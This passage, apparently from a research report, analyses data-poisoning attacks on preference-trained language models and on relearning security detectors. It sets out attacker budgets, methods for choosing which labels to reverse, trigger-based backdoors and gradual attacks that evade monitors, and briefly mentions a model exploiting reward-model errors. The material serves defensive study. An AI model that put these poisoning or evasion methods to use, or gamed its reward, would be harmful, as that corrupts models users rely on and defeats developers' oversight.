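A flipped preference on one pair also does not amount to a change in values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics throughout training and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on real conversations raised one model's average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of that stage. DPO on a widely used preference dataset moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate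 change by more than 13 points.

This is probably because the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets usually express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers differed clearly in values, preference training did reshape the model. An attacker therefore gains little by approving one of two almost equally candid replies, however recent the label is. Choosing between a candid reply and an openly flattering one has more effect, but the attacker may need to write prompts that produce such a pair.

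### When the poison outlasts the labels

If the developer starts each training round from the previous round's model, a preference learned from poisoned labels can persist in the model's parameters after those labels have lost nearly all their weight.

Liu and colleagues examined this by starting from models that already leaned towards one party, some of them almost completely. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the lean, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data left the lean almost unchanged. The DPO formula implies this if the leaning model is also the reference, because evenly split labels fit a reward gap of zero, which leaves the model where it started. Under DPO, models with extreme leanings needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance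 with any mixture of answers.

DPO should recover fairly easily on the haiku, where honest raters split 80 to 20, but a value on which they split 52 to 48 might stay where the attacker left it. The attacker faces the same resistance at the beginning, when they have to move a model that honest feedback has already shaped.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of starting each training round when no attacker was involved. The experiments ran for four rounds with a small language model and used a larger reward model to simulate the human raters. The trained model sometimes learned to exploit errors in its own reward model, and its answers got worse by the simulated raters' standard. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable remedy, especially when the reward model was trained on all the data collected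 so far. Models that continued from the previous round's version failed to recover after a bad second round, partly because their answers had become less varied, which limited what later training could learn from them.

Studies of other kinds of poisoning also find slow or partial recovery. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), DPO on 10,000 clean samples of mathematical reasoning weakened an attack on a small reasoning model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time and the model lost some useful ability. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports an attack that made models switch language when they saw a trigger. The attack worked almost perfectly at first under every poisoning schedule, then faded over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at rates that differed between schedules. With only three cases to compare, the researchers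 did not try to explain the difference. The 13.5-round half-life applies to the labels' weight, and the behaviour may take much longer to fade.

### Raters can judge only what the model writes

Honest users can correct a flattering model by preferring candid answers, but only if the model still produces some. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* how this correction can fail. They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, but preference training still raised the share of answers containing it from 19 per cent to practically all.

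Hahm and colleagues then collected new rankings of the trained model's answers, added them to the old ones and trained again from the initial model. Since nearly every new answer contained the word, most new pairs had it in both answers, and ranking those pairs provided no evidence for or against it. By the fifth round, these pairs had diluted the earlier ones enough to suppress most of the bias, though the gains in quality also slowed. This recovery depended on restarting from the initial model, which a developer who trains continuously does not do.

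In the haiku example, suppose the poisoned model gives the candid reply 1 per cent of the time. Only about 2 per cent of randomly drawn pairs will then include one candid and one flattering reply, so recovery from the attack that controlled 20 rounds would take roughly 70 rounds instead of 11. Meanwhile, the old honest pairs that contained both kinds of reply would keep losing weight.

An attacker who sees too little flattery at the start can prompt for more, but ordinary users have no reason to prompt for the candour they are missing.

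### If the developer tunes γ to the labels

So far γ has been fixed. If the developer instead sets γ according to how far the labels have moved, a poisoning campaign that looks like drift will lower γ and further increase the weight of the attacker's labels. This is an inference from Son and colleagues' formulas; they did not test it.

In their formula, 1 − γ grows with the square root of the drift budget. If a campaign makes past drift look four times as large, a γ of 0.95 becomes 0.90. The last ten rounds then hold 65 per cent of the weight instead of 40, and an attacker can flip the haiku by fully controlling five rounds instead of ten. After the attacker stopped, the lower γ would also halve their weight every 6.6 rounds, unless the developer raised γ again.

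Son and colleagues' rule for sudden switches would respond more sharply to recent labels, because it puts about 99 per cent of the weight on labels from after the switch. If a developer mistook a ten-round campaign for a real change of opinion, the rule would give a γ of about 0.54. An attacker active for those ten rounds would then need about 38 per cent of the labels in each round, compared with 93 per cent at γ = 0.95.

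The closest experimental evidence shows that tuning can also work in the developer's favour. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tuned a penalty that keeps the parameters of simpler classifiers small. They chose its strength by checking the trained classifier against a small set of trusted examples. As they added poisoned data, this procedure selected a stronger penalty, which partly offset the damage.

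A developer could choose γ in the same way, by testing which value best predicts the judgements of a few trusted raters. Poisoned recent labels would predict those judgements badly, so the test would tend to lead to a higher γ, which gives older labels more weight. If the developer tested against the newest user feedback instead, the test would also include the attacker's labels, and a low γ would look better. The trusted raters would also have to keep up with real changes in opinion, or the procedure would hold the model to outdated preferences.

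## What happened when attackers targeted security systems that keep relearning?

Security engineers had to choose between old and recent data long before anyone trained a chatbot on user feedback. Spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for signs of an attack, both learn from examples. Both go out of date, because spammers change their wording and network traffic changes with the programs people run. Operators therefore retrain these systems on recent data, often every week, and some of that data comes from the spammers and attackers the systems should stop.

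Researchers began studying this weakness in the mid-2000s. They proved how far an attacker can push a simple learner that forgets old data, and they tested attacks that grow a little with each retraining. They ran these attacks themselves on recorded or simulated data, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how often real attacks happen.

### How attackers get into the training data

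An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it, so it can catch new kinds of attack. But it has to learn from ordinary traffic, and there is too much of that to check by hand, so an outsider who sends traffic to the network also adds to the training data. Developers of malware classifiers have a similar problem. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that training samples often come from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. Attackers can supply samples to both.

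A common safeguard is to retrain only on data that the current detector accepted as normal. This prevents an attacker from feeding the detector examples of the planned attack, but the attacker can still send something slightly unusual, wait for retraining to widen or shift the definition of normal, and then send something a little more unusual. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack.

### Dragging a running average

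Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this strategy can go against one of the simplest detectors. The detector represents each request as a point in space, so that similar requests lie close together. For web requests, it can count how often each sequence of three bytes occurs. It stores the average of the points it has learned from, called the centre c, and accepts a new point only if it lies within a fixed distance r of c. Each accepted point x then moves the centre slightly:

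new c = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the number of points in the detector's memory. The attacker tries to move the accepted region until it covers a particular exploit. They can add points but cannot change or delete anyone else's. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the method and the centre's current position. They argue that security should not depend on keeping the method secret, and that someone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the centre.

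Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker moves the centre fastest by placing each point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. The centre then moves by r/n, the region moves with it, and the next point can go slightly farther out. They measure the attacker's progress as the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the exploit, in units of r.

What happens next depends on the detector's memory. If it keeps every point, its memory grows from n to n + i after i attack points, and each further point counts for less. The displacement is then the sum 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i), which is at most

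D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the detector holds its memory at n points, every attack point moves the centre by the same amount, and

D = i/n

Suppose n is 1,000 and the exploit requires a displacement of five radii. With unlimited memory, the attacker needs at least 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1) points, or about 147,000. With fixed memory, they need 5,000.

The exact formula D = i/n belongs to a rule that Kloft and Laskov call average-out. To make room for a new point, the detector removes a copy of the current average instead of any particular old point. One can rewrite its update as

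new c = (1 − 1/n) · old c + (1/n) · x

A point that arrived k points ago therefore has weight (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^k. This is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − 1/n, the same form as the earlier case of a model that trains only on each round's new labels, with α = 1/n. Here the discount applies per point rather than per round. If a developer collects 100,000 labels a round and uses γ = 0.95 per round, the training process has a memory of about 20 rounds, so the corresponding n is roughly two million labels.

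Kloft and Laskov treat a sliding window, which drops the oldest point, as essentially equivalent to average-out. Solving the window's own recurrence for the same example suggests that it is even easier to drag:

| Displacement | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, exponential discount | Points needed, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
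| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

The window is weaker because after 1,000 arrivals it has dropped all its honest points, while the discount still gives them about 37 per cent of the weight.

A detector can instead discard the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored points varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on this rule and found that the centre still moved at a steady rate. It moved faster when the points had more dimensions, and in high dimensions the rule was less secure than average-out. They then tried the attack on real web requests, with 250 training points and 20 kinds of exploit. The attacker succeeded every time, adding at most 35 per cent as many points as the detector started with.

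### The attacker's share sets a ceiling

The figures so far assume that the attacker supplies every new point. On a busy network, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest user otherwise. Honest points scatter around the original centre, so on average each one pulls the centre back by D/n, while each hostile point pushes it forward by 1/n. The expected displacement changes from one point to the next by

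(ν − (1 − ν) · D)/n

Progress stops when the push and the pull balance, at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the attacker approaches this ceiling but never passes it, however long the attack continues. With ν at 5 per cent, the ceiling is about 0.053 radii. To reach one radius, the attacker must supply half of all traffic, and to reach the five radii of the example, five sixths (83 per cent). Kloft and Laskov point out that this guarantee is much stronger than the one unlimited memory gives against an attacker with full control, who can always get farther by sending more points.

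The ceiling does not depend on n. A shorter memory only brings the attacker to it sooner, which agrees with the earlier result that an attacker who sends a constant share of the points gains nothing from the discount. With n = 1,000 and ν at 5 per cent, the centre gets 90 per cent of the way to the ceiling after about 2,400 points, of which the attacker sent about 120.

A shorter memory makes the centre less steady. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii when n is 1,000 and up to 0.075 when n is 100. In the second case, chance could move the centre farther than the attack does on average, and an attacker who can observe the centre could wait until chance moves it in a helpful direction.

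The proof also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, the region leaves some honest points outside as it moves. The detector flags these points and doesn't learn from them, so less honest traffic pulls the centre back and the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a version that monitors false alarms. If the share of honest traffic it rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier state and switches learning off for a while. With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, the ceiling rises only to 0.058 radii.

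To see whether these limits matter for real exploits, Kloft and Laskov measured how far the 20 kinds of exploit lay outside the region that a detector had learned from 1,000 recorded web requests. They were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii away, so an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. For one of the harder exploits, the formula predicted a threshold of 15.2 per cent, and a simulated attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16. The theory was therefore accurate, but it offers limited reassurance, because even a ceiling as low as a twentieth of a radius would only just keep out the nearest exploit, at 0.058 radii.

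### How much of this carries over to preference training?

The theorem assumes that older data loses influence on the learner exactly as it would under a discount factor, and that the attacker can only add data. Both assumptions match discounted preference training, but other parts of the analogy are weaker.

Kloft and Laskov's attacker has to work gradually because the detector rejects any point beyond r. Preference training has no such test built in, so unless the developer has added a filter, a vote for the flattering haiku review counts in full on the first day, however far flattery is from the model's present values. An attacker on a chatbot might still poison gradually to get past a release gate or a drift audit, but would not need to do so to get labels into the training data.

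Honest data also behaves differently in preference training. In the theorem, honest points keep arriving around the original centre, so they pull harder the farther the centre has moved. Chatbot raters can choose only between replies the current model writes, so picking the more candid of two flattering replies may move the model back only a small step. If attackers and honest raters can both move the model only in small steps from its current position, their effects may not balance at any modest displacement, and the outcome would depend on which side supplies more labels. This is a conjecture about preference training, not a result from the paper.

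On the other hand, a label can't be more extreme than a vote for flattery, whereas the detector's attacker can place points farther and farther out as the region moves. The attacker's labels therefore shift the average label by at most a fraction ν of the distance to unanimous support for flattery, and ν is less than ν/(1 − ν).

Finally, a detector's accepted region moves exactly as far as its centre, whereas a language model can amplify a slim majority of the labels, as in the first section's haiku example. Limiting how far the labels can move therefore does not limit the model's movement.

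### Poisoning a network monitor week by week

An average is unusually easy to analyse, but many detectors learn something more complicated. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a method for monitoring an entire backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. They used records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs, which logged the traffic on 54 links every five minutes.

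The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns capture nearly all of the variation. The detector describes each new measurement as a mixture of these patterns and examines what is left over. A large remainder suggests something abnormal, such as a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a target with traffic to knock it offline.

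To hide a future flood, the attacker makes traffic along its intended path vary more during the week of training. PCA learns normal patterns from variation in traffic, so it begins to treat swings on that path as normal. When the flood comes, most of it fits the learned patterns and the remainder stays small. The attacker in this study controlled a single hub and added meaningless traffic, known as chaff, to the path they planned to flood. The more effective of two methods added most chaff when the path was already busy, which increased the variation more than adding it at random times.

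On clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the chosen path doubled that rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. In the gradual version, the attacker increased the traffic by 5 per cent a week for three weeks and then had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. Rubinstein and colleagues found that giving the detector more patterns to work with did not protect it.

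*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains why weekly retraining does not stop the gradual attack. Each week, the operator trains a new detector from scratch on that week's traffic, after removing whatever the previous detector flagged. The first week's chaff is too small to flag, so it enters the training data and makes the next detector tolerant enough to let through a larger amount. The poison's effect carries over even though no parameters do, because each detector filters the training data for the next. Preference training could have the same weakness if a developer used the current reward model to discard labels that looked wrong. Restarting from a clean language model each round would not remove a bias that had already entered the filter.

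According to the 2009 account, the gradual attack could raise the rate of missed floods as high as a one-week attack could, using far less chaff but taking longer. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper from the same year, describes a similar tradeoff, in which the attacker needs much less traffic but moderately more time.

The attacker also needed little information. Rubinstein and colleagues compared an attacker who knew nothing about current traffic, one who could see current traffic on the path they controlled, and an unrealistically powerful one who knew present and future traffic everywhere and could add chaff on any link. Their analysis of a simplified problem showed that even the most powerful attacker does best by adding chaff only on the path of the planned flood. Someone who wants to change a chatbot's behaviour on one subject may likewise have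 little reason to submit labels on others, except to look like an ordinary user.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attack on several weeks of simulated traffic whose general character stayed the same. They simulated the traffic because the six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the detector to work reliably from week to week, even without an attacker. They consider the simulated weeks an easy case in which the detector should have succeeded, which makes its failure more significant. But an important limitation is that the test did not require distinguishing the attack from legitimate drift, which they describe as difficult for any such detector.

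### A detector based on medians

Rubinstein and colleagues' replacement, ANTIDOTE, also looks for common patterns but measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which a few extreme measurements can dominate because it depends on squared distances from the mean. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the measurements' distances from their own median.

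The five values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.1 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, while the median absolute deviation is still 1. Statisticians describe this resistance by a method's breakdown point, the fraction of the data an adversary must control to change the result arbitrarily. An adversary can do this to the mean by controlling a single value, but needs about half the values to do it to the median.

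ANTIDOTE also changes the threshold for raising an alarm. The original threshold was based on a normal distribution of remainders, but large remainders turned out to be more common than they would be in a normal distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced it with a threshold based on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimated that distribution from medians as well.

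One demonstration used a large dose of poison, labelled as 35 per cent, from the all-knowing attacker. The main pattern that ordinary PCA had learned swung sharply towards the attacker's chosen path, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Across the wider tests, ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between missed floods and false alarms under attack, and it performed about as well as ordinary PCA when there was no attack. That last result matters when deciding whether to use a defence, because a network spends most of its time without an attacker.

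This defence does not transfer directly to preference labels. It works because chaff produces extreme measurements, but a label has only two values, so a hostile label is never an outlier. In the haiku example, the median label flips at the same attacker share as the ordinary fitted preference. A developer could use medians only on quantities that can be extreme, such as the number of labels from one account or the average opinion of a group of users.

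### One per cent of the mail

A spam filter is closer to preference training because it learns from examples with labels. SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time, gave every word a score based on how often it had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

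The filter treats a score near 1 as evidence of spam and a score near 0 as evidence of legitimate mail. It adjusts the scores of rarely seen words, then combines the most informative scores to judge a message.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to ruin a spam filter that an organisation periodically retrains on all incoming mail. The attacker sends messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also raises the spam score of every word in them, so legitimate mail that uses those words starts to look like spam. The attacker wants to make the filter so unreliable that people turn it off.

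The experiment used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When the attacker filled 1 per cent of the messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online discussions, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. This list worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

An attacker who sends 1 per cent of the mail can sharply change the score of a rare word. Suppose a word appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages. Its spam score is 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. After the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.83. If the attack messages also contain a word found in half of all messages of both kinds, that word's score rises only from 0.500 to 0.505. The rarer word's score changes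 more because the attacker sent 82 per cent of the messages that contain it. A subject that few chatbot users rate is in the same position as the rarer word.

The figure of 1 per cent also understates the attacker's effort. When attack emails made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other emails combined. An operator who checked message length would notice the attack at once, though Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to such checks. Preference training is less exposed to this trick because one click on a chatbot reply can't carry thousands of times more information than another.

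A narrower version of the attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid will probably use, like the names of the competitor's products and staff. With 300 attack messages added to 5,000 others, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the target messages.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes classification markedly worse. The defence caught every message in the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the narrow attack, because that attack harmed the classification of a future message unlike those in the test set. A second defence adjusted the filter's cut-offs to the scores it was currently producing. The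 filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the mail.

In all these experiments, the attack messages carried correct labels, so anyone checking the training data for mislabelled mail would have found nothing wrong. Spammers have also attacked the labels themselves by falsely reporting spam as "not spam" to webmail providers. This more closely resembles hostile feedback on a chatbot.

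### Why a water plant was harder to fool

The older studies targeted averages, PCA and word counts. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that neural networks, which language models also use, were harder to poison when used as detectors in industrial plants, even though their flexibility might be expected to make them easier to poison.

Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. The operator periodically retrains it on new readings that did not trigger an alarm. The attacker falsifies a sensor to cause damage, for example by reporting a low water level so that the plant keeps filling a full tank. The attacker must first feed in false readings that trigger no alarm,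 so that retraining on them makes the detector accept the planned attack. The retrained detector must also not raise alarms about normal operation.

Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and two methods for designing the poison. One moves step by step from normal readings towards the attack. The other calculates how each possible false reading would change the trained network. They tested both methods on ten attacks recorded at a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore, and neither method could hide any attack at full size.

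When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, four of the ten went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the detector's input stopped three of those, and a lower alarm threshold stopped the fourth. They suggest that physical processes protect the detector because the measurements constrain one another. For example, a reading that a tank is emptying contradicts readings that more water is flowing in than out. The network's small size may also have helped, since it left little room to change the network's response to the attack without changing its response to normal data.

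Preference data are far less constrained. Someone can want blunt comments on a business plan and praise for a poem without contradicting any physical law, and a language model has ample capacity to learn both. The water-plant detector's resistance is therefore evidence that neural networks can withstand gradual poisoning under favourable conditions, but chatbot feedback mostly lacks those conditions.

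Even at the plant, the protection was less complete than the first study suggested. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) simulated seven of the attacks by altering clean recordings, because the original data lacked the true readings during the attacks. With the step-by-step method, the attacker hid all seven from a detector that examined two readings at a time, and six from one that examined 30. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any target within the network's output range.

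Time was still a serious obstacle. Many attacks required more poison than the detector had training data, and Kravchik and colleagues note that normal changes in the plant would probably make the poison ineffective before the attacker finished. Normal drift helps the defender here, but in the network study it mainly made the attack harder to recognise.

They also found several defences with few drawbacks. A lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on this plant's data they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences of readings also helped, and lowered the detector's accuracy score by only 2 to 4 per cent. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, worked better than either alone, because detectors that learn from the same data in different ways are hard to mislead in the same direction. For one artificial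 attack, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector and 5 to fool the second, but 62 to fool both at once.

Recorded data don't show how a plant would respond to an attack. If a sensor reports a false level, the control system opens or closes valves, which changes the other readings and may expose the poisoning or weaken the planned attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests the step-by-step method on a simulated chemical process that reacts during the attack, and describes this reaction as an additional challenge for the attacker. Chatbot users also react when a model changes, but if it becomes more flattering, some may approve of the change.

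## How much poisoned preference data does it take to change a language model?

In published experiments, the amount of poisoned data needed ranges from about a hundred examples to a quarter or more of the dataset. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker can do and whether the attack uses a hidden trigger. The attacker's goal also matters, because models adopt some behaviours far more readily than others.

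### Attackers who can only give feedback

The weakest attacker can only type prompts and approve or disapprove of the replies. Hillel and colleagues had this attacker try to plant a false fact about an invented animal, plant false financial news about real companies and institutions, and make the model write code that skips a security check on web connections. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the standard test, they trained it on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences.

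An attacker can't approve an answer that the model never gives, and gains little if the model already gives it every time. Hillel and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that made the attacker's answer and the normal one about equally likely, and approved the attacker's answer when it appeared. Zephyr produced the attacker's answer in 68 per cent of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47 per cent and GPT-5 in 43 per cent. The researchers did not then train GPT-5, but prompting for the attacker's answer evidently works on a more capable model too.

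The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from verdicts on single answers and so suits thumbs-up buttons. Its loss for one verdict is

1 − σ(f·z)

where f is 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The quantity z is β times the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability above the reference model's, adjusted for how far the model has moved overall. A verdict pulls on the model with a strength proportional to σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 when z is 0 and about 0.10 when z is 2 or −2. In DPO, a label that contradicts what the model has learned pulls harder than one that agrees with it. In KTO, both pull equally. A hostile minority should therefore find it harder to wear down an established value, but honest users who are outnumbered on a subject should also find it harder to remove an established falsehood.

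| Attacker's goal | Attacker's option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Attacker's content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False fact about an invented animal | 51–65% | little or none |
| False financial news | 81% | little or none |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model chose the false fact 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 65 per cent after the attacker added the target question to each poisoned prompt. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write training examples directly, the rate was 97 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 93 per cent in open-ended answers, so having to work through the model's own replies weakens the attack. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the attack.

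The model rarely gave false facts when the question was open-ended. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40 per cent of them poisoned, it reverted to what it had learned before the attack. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that overriding a model's existing knowledge is harder than strengthening something it already knows how to do, such as writing code without the security check. Flattery is probably more like writing insecure code, since models already flatter without being asked.

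The attack was much weaker under DPO. The rate for the false fact was 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. The 11 per cent is well below the 51 per cent under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

DPO can teach a model to prefer an answer without reliably teaching it to write that answer. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers the model wrote for new prompts. This may be because DPO widens the gap between two answers, which can happen by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one likely. Even if an answer with a probability of one in a million becomes a hundred times likelier, it will appear only about once in 10,000 responses.

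### Attackers who can reverse labels

A dishonest rater at a data supplier judges pairs that someone else has chosen, but can mark the worse answer as better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, reversed labels in this way to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They reversed 5 per cent of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 pairs, where each label recorded which answer was less harmful, and then trained LLaMA-7B on the dataset with full RLHF.

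To choose which labels to reverse, they first selected pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer. They then kept the pairs that a clean reward model scored as nearly equal, since reversing those would do the least damage to safety. Of these, they reversed the pairs with the largest difference in length.

The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one on 73 per cent of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tried reversing randomly chosen labels among the pairs with a shorter preferred answer. Choosing at random made the attack weaker, since answers were longer on only 57 per cent of prompts, and easier to notice, since the share of harmful answers rose to 13.7 per cent.

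Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, reversed labels in a set of 42,537 pairs about harmlessness and trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each. When they added a trigger to the poisoned prompts and chose pairs at random, they needed to poison 4 to 5 per cent of the data to make a model give harmful answers. They then trained a model on the clean data and used it to find the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. When they reversed those, they needed only about 0.5 per cent, or 212 pairs. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 gave answers that GPT-4 rated 3.4 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 when they had picked the same number of pairs at random.

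Without a trigger, reversing a well-chosen 25 per cent of the labels had about the same effect as reversing 50 per cent at random. Reversing half the labels at random leaves a dataset with no overall preference, so about 10,600 well-chosen reversals were roughly enough to cancel what a model would learn from it about harm. An attack without a trigger clearly needed much more poisoned data than one with a trigger, though the comparison with 212 is not exact because the two tests aimed for different levels of harm.

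An ordinary chatbot user could not choose labels this way, because the method requires access to the dataset and a model trained on it. Using a different model to choose them would not help much either. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared only 22 per cent of their most influential 0.5 per cent of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that poisoning had a stronger effect with more passes through the data and with a lower β, which lets the model move farther from its reference model.

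The most recent work on reversed labels asks for the smallest set that will produce a chosen model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the simplified model in which reversing a label always changes that pair's pull on the parameters by the same amount. If the developer's training were to start at the attacker's target model, the honest data would pull it away again with some total force g. The attacker needs reversals whose combined effect cancels g. Each one contributes at most 2β, so

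number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the size of the total pull. Finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally hard in general, and the paper proposes two approximate methods. On 50 pairs from Reddit votes, both recovered a planted set of 7 reversals exactly. The slower method took 0.69 seconds and the faster about a seventh of a millisecond. Retraining on the poisoned labels moved the small test model 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by total difference in probabilities, and left it within about 0.012 of the target.

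In these tests, the researchers chose targets that they knew a few reversals could reach, and they did not train a full language model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many labels an attacker would need to poison a chatbot. The formula is more useful because it shows which honest data hinder the attacker.

### Attackers who can write the answers

An attacker who adds complete pairs to a public dataset doesn't have to wait for the model to produce a useful reply. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs (1 per cent) to 349,000 from Reddit, and 2,000 pairs (4.6 per cent) to 44,000 from a dataset of helpful conversations. The attack used no trigger. Some pairs ranked an answer that mentioned a target company, group or organisation in the attacker's chosen tone above an ordinary rejected answer. Others taught the reward model to reject mentions of the target in the opposite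 tone.

The poison entered two stages of training. The 11-billion-parameter language model first learned to imitate preferred answers, including the attacker's. A 3-billion-parameter reward model learned from the preference pairs. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They repeated this step three times.

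On average, the poisoned reward models ranked the attacker's answers above the original preferred ones in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, while their accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10 per cent of top-ranked answers. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In 10 of the 12 combinations with a positive tone, at least 95 per cent of answers eventually contained the wanted mention. Negative attacks were harder, and in five of them the share never rose above 3 per cent.

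The repeated selection amplified a preference that was weak at first. The attack succeeded in every case where the language model already produced the mention the attacker wanted more than 5.3 per cent of the time after imitation training. But the strongest attacks were easy to notice, since a model that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, relevant or not, would soon attract attention.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models under the same attacks. All were trained with DPO, and the trigger was a short everyday question. One attack poisoned 3 per cent of the preference pairs to make models mention a target, which was a company, a politician or a political topic. Averaged over four targets, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9b, and by 82 points in the most vulnerable,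 Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters were the most vulnerable.

They also varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The logarithm of the frequency of the wanted mention rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama-3-8b and the target Tesla, their fitted equation gives these values:

| Poisoned share of pairs | Answers that mention Tesla |
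|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

For this model and target, the first percentage point of poison has almost no visible effect, but each further point multiplies the frequency by about four. A developer who saw no effect at 1 per cent therefore could not assume that 5 per cent would be safe. This pattern seems to differ from Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

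### Does the number matter more than the share?

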